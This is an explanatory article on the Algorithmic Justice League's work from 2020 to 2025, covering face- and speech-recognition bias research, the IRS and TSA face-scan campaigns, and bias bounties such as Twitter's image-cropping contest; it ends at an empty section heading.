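# The Algorithmic Justice League after Coded Bias, 2020 to 2025

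## The organization, the documentary and Voicing Erasure

The Algorithmic Justice League (AJL) is a non-profit advocacy organization based in Cambridge, Massachusetts. It campaigns against algorithmic harm, meaning injury, loss or unfair treatment that an automated system causes or contributes to. Its methods include research, art and petitions. The computer scientist Joy Buolamwini founded it in 2016, while she was a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab.

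Buolamwini studied computer science at Georgia Tech and education at Oxford before she came to MIT. *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini* (2019), which she submitted to the science committee of the US House of Representatives, traces AJL to her experience with face-analysis software that did not detect her dark-skinned face until she put on a white mask. She calls the wider problem the coded gaze, meaning the priorities and prejudices of a technology's makers that show in how it treats people. If the people who build and test a system mostly have light skin, and so do the faces in their data, the system can fail on everyone else without its makers intending or noticing it.

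### What Gender Shades measured

Buolamwini's best-known research tested that suspicion quantitatively. In *Gender Shades* (2018), she and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft Research, tested three commercial products, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. They used the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries because women hold many of the seats and because the populations lie towards either the lighter or the darker end of the range of skin color. A dermatologist determined each person's skin type on the six-step Fitzpatrick scale, and Buolamwini and Gebru counted types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker. Each product then had to label each portrait male or female.

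"Gender Shades" used a new set of photographs because lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% and 86.2% of the faces in two standard collections. A product could therefore make many errors on darker-skinned faces and still score well overall. The error rates on the new set were as follows.

| Product | All faces | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
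| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Darker-skinned women were about a fifth of the sample but accounted for well over half of each product's mistakes. Picture quality might have explained this, since the European portraits tended to be sharper and more uniform than the African ones. Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the analysis on the South African portraits alone, which were consistent in quality and included both lighter and darker faces. The pattern held, and Microsoft's product misclassified 23.8% of the darker women in that group and nobody else. They did not conclude that skin tone alone was the cause. Darker skin may go along with differences in facial geometry or in how women and men present themselves, and those features may have been just as scarce in the training data.

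None of this measures how often software mistakes one person for another. Choosing between two labels is a different task from face verification or face identification. Verification compares a face with one stored image to check that a person is who they claim to be. Identification compares a face with many stored images to find out who a person is, as police do when they search a database of mug shots. Buolamwini and Gebru left both to future work. Their result is a good reason to suspect similar gaps in matching, but the 34.7% is not a rate of false matches.

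### Coded Bias

The director Shalini Kantayya brought this research to a general audience in *Coded Bias*, a 90-minute documentary. By her own account, Kantayya did not know what an algorithm was until about three years before the film reached Netflix, and she came to the subject through Cathy O'Neil's book *Weapons of Math Destruction* and a TED talk by Buolamwini.

The documentary centers on Buolamwini, from the white mask to her appearance before Congress. Kantayya also shows Brooklyn tenants whose landlord wanted face recognition at the entrance to their building, a Houston teacher whom a scoring program had rated poorly, and passers-by whom London police stopped during street trials of face recognition.

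These cases raise two separate arguments against face recognition. The first is that it fails on darker skin, which better training data could address. Kantayya does not accept that as a sufficient answer. Devika Girish, who reviewed the film for *The New York Times*, summarized its larger claim about the technology: "even if it were perfect, it would infringe dangerously on people's liberties." A camera network that never errs is a better tool for tracking people at a demonstration. This second argument does not depend on error rates, so neither the findings in *Gender Shades* nor a more accurate algorithm can settle it.

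The film premiered at the Sundance festival in January 2020 and opened that November in cinemas, most of them virtual because of the pandemic. Its limited release grossed $10,236. Netflix began streaming it on April 5, 2021. All 52 reviews collected by Rotten Tomatoes were positive, and Metacritic's average from seven reviews was 73 out of 100. The film received an Emmy nomination.

The most common reservation about the documentary is that it includes little technical detail. Ashley Sosa, who gave it two and a half stars out of five in *Video Librarian*, wrote that viewers might count this for or against it, depending on what they already knew. That seems right, but a viewer who doesn't know the technical difference between labelling a face and matching it cannot tell which of the film's examples the research supports.

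Kantayya's company made *Coded Bias*, and AJL has used it as a campaign tool ever since. The group asks supporters to host screenings and to post their own experiences using the film's title as a hashtag. For the film's fifth anniversary, it organized a worldwide tour of screenings with the University of Oxford's Institute of AI Ethics. The tour's last event was held online on February 27, 2026, and its program included an award to someone who had been harmed by an AI system and had then acted to protect others, according to MIT Media Lab's *CODED BIAS 5th Anniversary Virtual Finale Event*.

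### Did this work stop sales to the police?

In June 2020 IBM, Amazon and Microsoft retreated from selling face recognition to the police. In a popular account, they did so because of Buolamwini's research and AJL's advocacy. On June 8 IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, wrote to Congress that the company was leaving the face recognition business. On June 10 Amazon announced a one-year pause on police use of its product, Rekognition. On June 11 Microsoft promised not to sell the technology to US police departments until a national law governed it.

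The account has some merit. Buolamwini's second audit, published with Inioluwa Deborah Raji in January 2019, covered Amazon. The Associated Press later reported that activists and the companies' own workers had pressed the companies to stop because the technology can misidentify people with darker skin. AJL did more than most to make that complaint familiar.

The timing is evidence against it. By June 2020, *Gender Shades* was more than two years old and the Amazon audit nearly a year and a half old. As late as February 2020, Andy Jassy, the head of Amazon's cloud business, was defending police use of Rekognition, according to CRN's *AWS Bans Cops From Using Rekognition For One Year*. Between February and June, a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, and protests followed. CRN ties Amazon's reversal directly to those protests, and much of Krishna's letter was about police reform.

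AJL was not the only critic. Fortune (2020) lists civil rights organizations and some of Amazon's own investors among those who had asked the company to stop. It also describes a 2018 test in which the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) ran members of Congress through Rekognition and got 28 false matches with mug shots. That test was of face identification, which is much closer to police practice than anything in *Gender Shades*. So "made them stop" is too strong. The audits had documented a problem that the companies could no longer deny, but after two years of evidence it still took the protests to end the sales.

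Evan Greer of the campaign group Fight for the Future told Fortune that Amazon's pause was "nothing more than a public relations stunt", and predicted that the company would spend the year improving its software and lobbying for friendly rules. Greer was too pessimistic in one respect, since Amazon extended the pause "until further notice" in May 2021, as Reuters reported in *Amazon extends moratorium on police use of facial recognition software* (2021). Amazon says it has kept its word.

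But the promise is narrow. When Computer Weekly asked whether it covered federal agencies such as the FBI, Amazon described a moratorium on police departments' use of one feature, face comparison. Biometric Update's *AWS says it's keeping its word on cops' use of Rekognition* reports that a former employee, Charles Forrest, alleges in a British lawsuit that Amazon broke even this promise by selling Rekognition to UK law enforcement, and that Amazon disputes the claim.

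It does not cover armies. Leaked documents indicate that an Israeli military department uploaded 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians in early 2024 for analysis with Rekognition. According to Bureau of AI's summary, *Israeli military reportedly uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon Rekognition*, the documents do not establish that the software decided any particular arrest, and Amazon replied that it cannot see what its customers run. After *The Guardian* reported the story, a group of Amazon workers started a petition against such sales, as Saunders (2026) describes in *Amazon Worker Intifada calls on company to investigate and cease facial recognition*.

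IBM's exit was also partial. In 2023 it took on a British government contract for a platform that matches faces and fingerprints for police and immigration officers. IBM said this was consistent with its 2020 position because the platform was not for mass surveillance. Amazon and Microsoft had said they were waiting for federal rules, but supporters of a moratorium on government use were still reintroducing their bill on September 25, 2026 (Mills, 2026, *Facial Recognition Moratorium Act Reintroduced*).

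### Voicing Erasure

*Voicing Erasure*, AJL's other project of early 2020, is a spoken-word piece about speech recognition rather than facial recognition. Its seven performers are Buolamwini; the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw; the former White House technology chief Megan Smith; the writers Safiya Noble, Ruha Benjamin and Sasha Costanza-Chock; and Allison Koenecke, who had just led a study of speech recognition.

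The piece makes two main complaints. One is that speech recognition works worse for Black speakers. In her testimony the year before, Buolamwini had said that people change their pitch or way of speaking to get the machine to recognize their words, which is part of what she calls the "exclusion overhead". The other complaint is about press coverage. According to the Algorithmic Justice League and VentureBeat, *The New York Times* covered Koenecke's study and quoted men on the team, but did not mention Koenecke or the other women. The title refers to both the speech that machines fail to recognize and the researchers the newspaper left out. The performers also object to voice assistants with female voices and obedient manners, and to devices that record people without their knowledge.

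Some press reports have since wrongly credited AJL with the study. Ten researchers from Stanford and Georgetown carried it out, and AJL's own page credits Koenecke. In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, Koenecke and colleagues (2020) tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on recorded interviews with 73 Black and 42 white speakers. They cut the interviews into short clips and matched clips from the two groups by the speaker's age and gender and the clip's length, which left 2,141 clips from each group and 19.8 hours of audio. Then they compared each machine transcript with a human one.

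They measured the word error rate, which is the number of words the machine substituted, dropped or inserted, divided by the number of words in the human transcript. Averaged over the five systems, it was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Black men had the highest average rate, at 41%. Microsoft's system had the lowest error rates, 27% for Black speakers and 15% for white speakers, and Apple's had the highest, 45% and 23%. If a transcript with more than half its words wrong is useless, then 23% of the Black speakers' clips produced useless transcripts, compared with 1.6% of the white speakers'.

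The study's results suggest that the higher error rate for Black speakers comes from the acoustic part of the systems, which turns sound into words, and probably from a shortage of Black voices in the training data. Vocabulary did not explain the gap, because the systems' vocabularies included 98 to 99% of the words that either group used. Grammar did not seem to explain it either. The researchers used three public language models in place of the companies' private ones, and the Black speakers' sentences were slightly easier for these models to predict. The researchers also compared 206 matched short phrases that Black and white speakers had said in identical words, and the error rate was still about twice as high for the Black speakers.

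The design's one real weakness is that all the white speakers were Californians and all the Black speakers came from the East, so region could explain some of the gap. Koenecke and colleagues reply that errors rose with the number of features of African American Vernacular English in a person's speech. In Rochester, New York, where the Black speakers used few such features, their error rates were close to those of white Californians.

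The gap persists in newer systems than the ones they tested. In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) ran nine freely downloadable models on recordings of Americans who all read the same set of prompts. Black speakers had the highest error rate of any ethnic group on every model, and their gap with white speakers was statistically significant on eight of the nine. The most accurate model got 8.5% of words wrong for Black speakers and 2.8% for white speakers. The difference has shrunk from 16 percentage points in the earlier systems to under 6, but the ratio between the error rates has grown from roughly two to three. Some of the apparent improvement comes from the choice of recordings, because reading aloud is easier to transcribe than an interview.

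Evidence on the commercial products is patchier. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025) reports average error rates of 20% for Black speakers and 15% for white speakers, but its tests date from 2022 and included only four speakers from each group. *Decoding disparities* (Zolnoori, Vergez and colleagues, 2024) found higher error rates in a harder setting, conversations between nurses and patients at home. The review *Automatic Speech Recognition in Healthcare in the Post-LLM Era* gives that study's median error rates for Amazon's general transcription service as 50% for Black patients and 33% for white patients.

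In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested whether time and scale were closing the gap for accents, which overlap with race but are not the same thing. Across 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025, the gap between standard accents and the worst-served accent narrowed significantly in only two of eight sets of recordings.

### Funding, people and the disputes that follow

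The Ford, MacArthur, Alfred P. Sloan, Rockefeller and Mozilla foundations and individual donors have funded AJL's projects. The few people who appear under its name include Buolamwini, Costanza-Chock as research director, and advisers such as Jaleesa Trapp and Alexis Hope, who hosted the tour's finale with Buolamwini. The group often works through partners. Other people made the film and conducted the speech study, and AJL took up and publicized both.

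Since *Coded Bias*, AJL has taken a side in three disputes. It opposes governments' use of face recognition to check identity, and has campaigned against it at the US tax agency and at airports. It also wants outsiders to have a larger role in searching AI systems for harms, and has published a report on bug bounties, programs that pay outsiders for reporting flaws. The third dispute is whether concern about existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or an equally irreversible catastrophe, draws attention from present harms. The main text on this dispute is Buolamwini's book *Unmasking AI*, in which she calls people harmed by AI systems the "excoded", but her views are not necessarily the organization's.

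## Should governments check identity by face recognition? The IRS and airport campaigns

The first of these disputes is about how governments should verify people's identities. In January 2022 AJL joined a campaign to stop the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, from requiring face scans for online accounts. In 2023 it began its own campaign against face scans by the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs security checkpoints at US airports.

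### How matching works and how it fails

Face recognition software turns a picture of a face into a set of numbers called a faceprint. It reports a match if the similarity between this faceprint and a stored one passes a threshold. Verification (1:1) compares the new faceprint with a single stored one, while identification (1:N) compares it with every faceprint in a gallery.

TSA uses both 1:1 and 1:N matching. At an ordinary checkpoint, the software compares the traveler's face with the photo on their ID, which is 1:1. Touchless ID, a faster lane for members of the agency's PreCheck program, uses 1:N. *Comply to Fly?* (Buolamwini, Raman and Dean, 2025) explains that Touchless ID sends the traveler's picture to a government cloud service, which searches photos of everyone due to travel through that airport that day.

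Either method can fail to match two images of the same person (a false negative) or match images of two different people (a false positive). Raising the threshold reduces false positives but causes more false negatives. At a 1:1 checkpoint, a false negative means an honest traveler has to try again or wait while an officer checks the ID by eye, and a false positive lets someone through on another person's ID. In a 1:N search of a watch list, a false positive makes an innocent person a suspect. TSA's gallery contains expected travelers, not suspects, but AJL worries that this could change.

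The risk of a wrong match grows with the size of the gallery. Suppose, for illustration, that the software wrongly matches two different people once in every 100,000 comparisons. An impostor at a 1:1 checkpoint then has a 1 in 100,000 chance of passing. If the software instead searches a gallery of 10,000 faces for someone who isn't in it, the chance of at least one wrong match is 1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^10,000, or about 10%. With 100,000 faces it is about 63%. (This treats the comparisons as independent, which is only roughly true.) An agency can therefore quote a very low error rate for single comparisons and still run searches that often point to the wrong person.

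### The case against and the case for

AJL's first objection is bias, since the software makes more mistakes with some groups than with others. It also argues that people who need a tax record or have a flight to catch cannot realistically refuse a scan. Its third objection is security, because people cannot replace their faces as they would a stolen password. A breach in 2019 exposed images of 184,000 travelers from a trial by the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), TSA's parent department. Finally, AJL expects the technology to spread. Buolamwini and colleagues argue that because American courts protect privacy where people can reasonably expect it, each place where face scans become normal could weaken the claim to privacy in the next.

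Early on, AJL supported regulating face recognition. In May 2020 Buolamwini and three academic computer scientists, Vicente Ordóñez, Jamie Morgenstern and Erik Learned-Miller, called for a federal office to oversee it. They modeled their proposal on the Food and Drug Administration, which sorts medical devices by risk and clears them for specific uses. Congress has not created such an office.

Supporters of face checks say they prevent fraud and help more people get online access. Without such a check, a thief with a stolen Social Security number can pass for its owner. Charles Rettig, the IRS commissioner at the time, said a million people a week had been trying to create accounts under the old system, which authenticated only 40% of them. The rest had to phone or visit an office. Biometric Update's *Chastened IRS plays down biometrics for taxpayers, starts service for tax preparers* reports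 that the figure rose to more than 70% with ID.me, the private company that the IRS hired to check identities. Rettig also said that the government's own sign-in service, Login.gov, could handle fewer than 30 transactions per second when the IRS needed 1,500.

These are an agency head's figures in defense of his own contract. They also compare two whole sign-in systems, so they don't show how much the selfie contributed. But if they are roughly right, the old system turned away up to 600,000 people a week, and a campaign against its replacement has to say what should happen to them. (ID.me, on the same figures, may still have failed nearly 300,000.)

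The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, adds that critics generalize from bad algorithms. *The Critics Were Wrong* (2020), by Michael McLaughlin and Daniel Castro of ITIF, concludes from tests by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that the most accurate algorithms showed small or undetectable differences between demographic groups. In the same tests, from 2019, false positive rates differed by a factor of up to 100 between countries of origin. Both findings can be true because products vary so much, and ITIF's remedy is to buy a good product.

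### The IRS retreats, partly

The IRS introduced its new sign-in system in November 2021. Taxpayers had to photograph an identity document and take a selfie for ID.me, although the IRS let people with older usernames keep using them until summer 2022. The plan drew little public opposition until January 2022.

ID.me had said it used only 1:1 matching. On January 26, 2022, the news site CyberScoop reported that the company's chief executive, Blake Hall, had acknowledged on LinkedIn that it also ran 1:N searches. Fight for the Future publicized the admission the same day in *ID.me Lied About the Facial Recognition Tool it Sold to the IRS* (2022), which also called the difference between 1:1 and 1:N "moot" because both create a massive database. That is wrong as a general claim, since a system can compare a selfie with an ID and then delete the selfie. The admission still damaged ID.me, because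 the company had used the distinction to reassure people.

A white paper from ID.me described both kinds of matching but defined "facial recognition" as identification only, which excluded the company's main product. In *The IRS Should Stop Using Facial Recognition*, published in *The Atlantic* in late January, Buolamwini argued that this definition should make readers doubt ID.me's trustworthiness.

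On January 29, AJL, Fight for the Future, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and other groups launched a petition at DumpID.me. They asked the IRS to cancel the plan and asked the government to investigate how it had come to hire the company. On February 7, the Treasury Department confirmed that the IRS would drop the face recognition requirement.

The IRS made face recognition optional, although the campaigners had announced that the agency was dropping it. Krebs on Security's *IRS selfies now optional, biometric data to be deleted* (2022) describes how, on February 21, the agency offered taxpayers a live interview as an alternative but kept the biometric check for anyone who chose it. The IRS promised to delete the images it had already collected and called the arrangement a short-term solution while it prepared to adopt Login.gov. The campaign won taxpayers a way to avoid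 the scan, but it did not end the agency's use of ID.me.

AJL's share of even this result is modest. Fight for the Future's *Under pressure from activists & lawmakers, IRS drops plan* credits that group with having "led the charge", alongside AJL, EPIC and lawmakers of both parties. Campaign groups have an interest in claiming such credit, and there is reason for caution about the petition's effect. The Treasury was already looking at alternatives when the groups launched it, according to Fight for the Future's earlier announcement, *Grassroots pressure from rights groups mounts as Treasury considers other options* (2022). Federal News Network attributes the change of course to criticism from Congress and from associations. Most plausibly, journalists and Fight for the Future made the plan a scandal and Congress made it hard to continue. AJL, like EPIC, added its name and expertise, and Buolamwini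 explained to a general audience why the 1:N searches mattered.

### What the IRS and ID.me do now

In 2026 the IRS tells taxpayers on its sign-in page that they need an account with either Login.gov or ID.me. Consumer Rights Wiki's *ID.me terms required for IRS sign-in* (2026) notes that people who only want to pay a bill can use Direct Pay without signing in.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2025 that ID.me was still the only company verifying identities for the IRS at the level that requires evidence such as a selfie. Users had accessed services at that level more than 150 million times between 2021 and 2024. In December 2025, the IRS removed Login.gov as a sign-in option for tax professionals who file electronically, according to its *IRM Procedural Update* (2025).

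ID.me has meanwhile gained business. In January 2026 the IRS awarded it a no-bid contract worth more than $1 billion. In late October the Treasury began requiring ID.me for TreasuryDirect, the only website where people can buy and redeem US savings bonds. Senators Ron Wyden and Elizabeth Warren asked the Treasury to delay the change (Bracken, 2026, *Treasury, IRS use of third-party ID verification under fire*). They noted that many bondholders are elderly and that the White House budget office has told agencies to use Login.gov.

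ID.me says it never sells or shares biometric data and does not match it against "outside databases". That wording does not rule out a 1:N search among its own users, the practice that caused controversy in 2022. According to PPC Land's *IRS forces Americans to use ID.me*, the IRS says ID.me deletes selfies and other biometric data from people who verify their identity for the IRS, except where it suspects fraud.

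Moving to Login.gov would remove the private company from the process but would not end face matching. Login.gov also checks selfies at this level, though people can visit a post office instead. Bracken mentions a 2024 report in which the Treasury's inspector general for tax raised concerns about Login.gov's security.

### Freedom Flyers and the airport survey

TSA used face recognition at 16 airports in early 2023 and at more than 250 by May 2025. AJL's campaign against it, Freedom Flyers, tells travelers they may refuse the scan and asks them to fill in a "TSA scorecard" about what happened. *Comply to Fly?*, published in July 2025, is based on these scorecards.

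AJL received 864 responses, of which Buolamwini and colleagues analyzed 420, from 91 airports. They excluded trips before March 2024, the point at which TSA considered the program fully operational, and experiences with border officers or at airline boarding gates. Of the respondents analyzed, 55.5% saw no sign saying that they could opt out, and 74% said they received no clear information about the program. Only four reported that an officer had asked aloud for their consent. The report's headline figure of 99% refers to the other 416.

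Opting out usually worked for those who tried it. Of the 237 people who asked, 195 succeeded, 29 failed and 13 were not sure. The answers of the 174 who did not ask are more troubling for TSA:

| Why they did not ask to opt out | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Did not know they could | 83 |
| Officer scanned them before they had a chance | 48 |
| Felt uncomfortable or feared consequences | 35 |
| Simply answered no | 8 |

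Twenty-three respondents said officers had told them something false, for example that the scan was mandatory or that refusing would put them on a list. Of the 192 who described how officers treated them, 130 reported bad treatment.

These percentages are not estimates for air travelers in general, because AJL recruited respondents through its website, newsletters and social media, in the same campaign that taught people to refuse. Of those who answered the question, 58% had asked to opt out, which must be far above the rate in an ordinary security line. Travelers at Boston Logan, AJL's local airport, submitted 49 of the 420 responses, and one of them said they would have felt uncomfortable asking to opt out if they had not attended an AJL webinar.

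This could distort the results in either direction. People with a grievance are more likely to fill in a form, which would make TSA look worse. But people AJL has warned about the scans are more likely to look for the signs and insist on their rights, so ordinary passengers may miss more signs and succeed less often when they object. Surveying a random sample of passengers leaving checkpoints would show which way the results are distorted.

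The survey is much better evidence that certain failures happen than of how often they happen. TSA's policy says that travelers may decline "without recourse", that declining takes no longer, and that officers must treat everyone with respect. Unless many respondents invented their stories, officers at several airports have broken each of these rules. The 99% figure is probably the least distorted by recruitment, since whether an officer offers a choice depends little on how the passenger heard about the survey. But TSA relies mainly on signs to inform people, so the figure describes the program's normal practice and doesn't show that officers broke a rule.

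The number has already been cited out of context. Van der Velde (2026), in *TSA's face scan is two programs*, found a guide to travelers' rights that attributed the remaining 1% to a DHS analysis.

AJL also compares its responses with the 97 complaints about face recognition that TSA identified between May 2023 and February 2024, and concludes that the agency was missing most of the discontent. The conclusion has some merit, because TSA's complaint system had no category for face recognition. But AJL asked people about their experiences, and asking for reports brings in more of them than waiting for complaints.

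TSA addressed the consent problem in a 2020 privacy assessment, well before the survey. It acknowledged a risk that passengers would not know it was taking their picture, but judged the risk "mitigated" because posing for a camera is obvious and signs would explain the rest. That deals with secrecy, but a passenger can see the camera and still believe that they have to stand in front of it.

### How large are the demographic differences?

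The best figures on TSA's software are in a May 2025 staff report from the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), an independent federal agency. Buolamwini and colleagues quote the report's error rates for the algorithm TSA uses in 1:1 matching.

The West African group had the highest false negative rate, at 0.21%, which was 1.09 times the average across groups. At that rate, the software would wrongly reject about 21 of every 10,000 West African travelers, compared with an implied average of about 19. The difference is real but small, and much smaller than the gaps of 30 percentage points and more in *Gender Shades*, which tested a different task.

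The differences in false positives are larger. West African women aged 65 and over had a rate 5.36 times that of Central American males aged 12 to 20. At a 1:1 checkpoint, this mostly means that an impostor could more easily use an older West African woman's ID. The difference could matter much more in a 1:N search. If the ratio carried over to the illustrative search of 10,000 faces above, the chance of a wrong match would be 10% for a group with the base rate and about 41% for the group with the higher rate.

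So the evidence for biased errors at ordinary checkpoints is now fairly weak, at least for this algorithm, while AJL's warning about 1:N searches is better supported. But these rates are for the algorithm alone, and lighting, cameras and old ID photos could make the results at a checkpoint worse. AJL has asked TSA to publish its error rates by age, race and gender. A fair comparison would also need the error rates of officers who check faces by eye.

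### The airport program and Congress in 2026

The program has kept growing. TSA uses checkpoint cameras at hundreds of airports and Touchless ID at 65, according to van der Velde. It is also adding automated gates with face recognition (Liang, 2026, *TSA, CBP expand biometric and digital ID programs for air travel*). Domestic travelers can still refuse the scan, as The BL:UF's *TSA's Face Scan Is Optional* (2026) confirmed in August.

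AJL's worry about data security has gained official support. In September 2026, the DHS inspector general published a summary of an audit that found a "significant weakness" in how the technology protects passengers' data. The details are secret (Cope and Ladun, 2026, *DHS Inspector General Finds That TSA is Not Properly Safeguarding*), which also makes it hard to judge whether the scans are worth having. In November 2024, twelve senators from both parties had complained that TSA had given Congress no evidence that it needed face recognition to catch forged documents, shorten lines or stop terrorists.

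Senators Jeff Merkley and John Kennedy introduced the Traveler Privacy Protection Act, a bill to restrict the program, in 2023. It was still in committee in September 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Four Audits, One Camera, and the Grade TSA Won't Show You* (2026). The moratorium bill that supporters revived that month goes further. It would require explicit permission from Congress for federal biometric systems, according to Kimery's *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium* (2026). Its sponsors are Representative Pramila Jayapal and four other Democrats, according to IANS's *US Congresswoman reintroduces bill to curb federal use of facial recognition* (2026).

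### Whether accuracy or an opt-out is enough

Accuracy gains answer one part of AJL's objection. If a 1:1 check rejects 21 in 10,000 people from the group it rejects most often, against an average of 19, bias in the software is a poor reason to shut it down. Better software doesn't answer the rest of the case, including the objection in *Coded Bias* that even a perfect system would threaten people's freedom. Greater accuracy also makes stolen faceprints more useful to a thief. Someone who cares mainly about unequal treatment should probably accept the ordinary checkpoint scan and oppose large 1:N searches, while someone who fears a general system for tracking people has reason to oppose both.

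On consent, AJL holds that "Opt-out does not work". It wants TSA to halt the scans until the public and Congress have considered them, and then to scan only people who actively choose it. TSA in effect replies that a person who can say no and doesn't has agreed. That is reasonable when people know about the choice before the scan and lose nothing by refusing. The scorecards show that these conditions sometimes aren't met, but not how often. Clearer signs and better training could fix much of the problem, but they can't remove the pressure of a uniformed officer and a line of impatient passengers, which is why AJL wants to change the default. But if the scans were opt-in, many people who don't mind them would never bother to sign up, and TSA would lose much of whatever speed or security it gains.

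TreasuryDirect also raises a harder question of consent than the airport does, because savers who refuse ID.me have been unable to use it since October 2026, while travelers who refuse face recognition can still fly.

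## Who should search AI systems for harms? Bug bounties and audits

AJL's airport survey collected complaints about a single program. In 2020 the group had begun a more ambitious project to let people report harm from any AI system and get help. It borrowed the idea from computer security, where companies pay outsiders to find flaws in their software.

### How a bug bounty works

In a bug bounty program, a company lists the products it wants tested and the kinds of flaw it will pay for. An outsider who finds such a flaw sends in a report with the steps to reproduce it. The company checks the report, judges how serious the flaw is, pays accordingly and fixes the software. Usually only the first person to report a flaw is paid. Platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd handle much of this work for companies.

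Google, Starbucks and the US Department of Defense run bug bounties, as do nine of the ten largest American IT companies, according to *Crowdsourcing from Hackers*. It is less clear how much these programs improve security. The same study reports nine major breaches in 2019 at firms with bounties and eight during the pandemic, while breaches at other firms rose from 71 to 97. A drop of one breach is too small to establish a trend, and firms that run bounties probably take other precautions too.

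### CRASH and the bug bounty report

AJL first called its project the Algorithmic Vulnerability Bounty. The Rockefeller Foundation's 2020 *New Venture Fund* grant was for "a participatory platform" where individuals and companies could identify and address harms from AI. AJL then renamed the project Community Reporting of Algorithmic System Harms (CRASH). Buolamwini led it with Costanza-Chock and the digital security researcher Camille François.

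The project's main publication, *Bug Bounties for Algorithmic Harms?*, came out in January 2022. Josh Kenway, François, Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini reviewed the literature and interviewed people who run bounties, including HackerOne's chief executive and the researchers behind the Pentagon's program. They also compared past and present ways of disclosing security flaws, and studied one bias bounty in detail. They broke a bounty down into eight design choices, which Kucenko, Dennler and He (2025), in *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties*, reproduce:

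| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Whose systems | Only organizations that agreed to receive reports, or any organization |
| Who may take part | Anyone, or invited researchers only |
| What counts as a flaw | A short list, or anything |
| What testers can see | Only what the public sees, or also code and documents |
| Who handles and checks reports | The organization, a platform, or both |
| What testers earn | No money, a payment per flaw, a contract fee or a salary |
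| What testers may publish | Everything after a set delay, only what the organization approves, or nothing |
| How long it runs | Continuously, or for a fixed period |

In security, companies usually control these choices. They pay the bug bounty platforms, so the platforms tend to side with them on questions such as whether a researcher can publish a finding. Kenway and colleagues recommend guaranteeing some form of public disclosure and protecting researchers who test a system without its owner's consent. They also recommend paying researchers fairly and recruiting well beyond computer science. AJL adds that a company needs "digestive systems", meaning staff and procedures to assess reports and act on them.

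### Twitter's bias bounty

The bounty they studied grew out of a complaint in September 2020, when Colin Madland, a PhD student, posted that Twitter's image-cropping software favored his white face over a Black colleague's. The software predicted where a viewer would look first and cropped the preview around that point. According to Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes* (2021), Twitter's machine-learning ethics team investigated for four months and found that the software tended to favor women over men and white people over Black people. Twitter partly retired the software in May 2021.

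That summer Twitter shared the model and its code again, and offered $7,000 in prizes to outsiders who could show harms that its team had missed. Entrants had from July 30 to August 6 to describe a harm, argue that it mattered and supply code to reproduce it. First prize was $3,500, second $1,000 and third $500, with $1,000 each for the most innovative and the most generalizable entries. One of the four judges was Twitter's head of security.

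Bogdan Kulynych, of the Swiss university EPFL, won by showing that the model favored young, slim, lighter-skinned faces. Other winners found that it rarely picked out people in wheelchairs, favored lighter-skinned emojis, and favored English text over Arabic script in memes.

Rumman Chowdhury, who directed the ethics team, hoped to make the contest permanent. Twitter's *Algorithmic bias bounty challenge* (2021) had announced "a one-off challenge", and the company, now X, has not held another public one.

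AJL liked parts of Twitter's scoring, such as the credit for explaining how a bias would hurt a community. Costanza-Chock objected to the extra points for harms that affect more people, because small groups sometimes suffer the worst harms. Costanza-Chock, who is trans, gave trans people as an example of a group the scoring would disadvantage. If a score were simply the number of people affected multiplied by severity, a harm to 1% of users would have to be 50 times as severe to score the same as a harm to half of them. Twitter's rubric was more complicated, but it also encouraged researchers to look for harms to larger groups.

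Kenway and colleagues also pointed out that Twitter had not published the winners' scores or rewarded the users who first raised the problem. Twitter had risked little, because the code was already public and it had already documented the model's bias.

### Are bounties worth having?

The main argument for company-run bounties is that they are cheap. Twitter's specialists spent four months on race and gender. Entrants in its week-long bounty, which offered $7,000 in prizes, then found problems with age, weight, disability and language. About 30 people or teams entered, so the prize money came to roughly $230 per entry, excluding staff time. The company that receives the reports can also change the software.

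Globus-Harris and colleagues have since worked out a more technical version, which Kucenko and colleagues summarize. A bounty hunter submits a group of people for whom a model does badly, together with a better model for that group. The organizer checks the pair on data the hunter has not seen and combines the new model with the old one, which reduces errors for that group and overall. But the scheme can't make up for people missing from the data, and its payments can depend on the size of the group, which brings back Costanza-Chock's objection.

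In *Bounty Everything*, Ellis and Stevens object to the low price itself, drawing on more than 40 interviews with bounty workers and security experts. Hunters do piecework on terms that vary by company, without employees' job security or access, and about 25 of Twitter's entrants were paid nothing. Ellis and Stevens argue that badly designed bounties use these workers to "prop up a business model centered on rapid iteration and perpetual beta", in which a company can release unfinished software because finding the faults later costs it so little.

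Companies also choose what outsiders may examine. Kayser-Bril of the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch called the cropping tool a "relatively unimportant algorithm" and noted that the algorithms behind Twitter's timeline and targeted ads stayed closed to outsiders.

AJL accepts much of this criticism but would reform bounties rather than abandon them. Costanza-Chock told Tech Brew that companies also need internal teams to vet their systems, outside auditors and "significant regulatory oversight". But most of AJL's conditions make bounties less attractive to companies. Disclosure is the clearest example. After Twitter's contest, NBC News ran a headline calling the company's algorithm racist, "ageist, ableist and Islamophobic". Few executives will volunteer for such coverage, so AJL's version of a bounty probably depends on a regulator requiring it.

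### A tenant locked out

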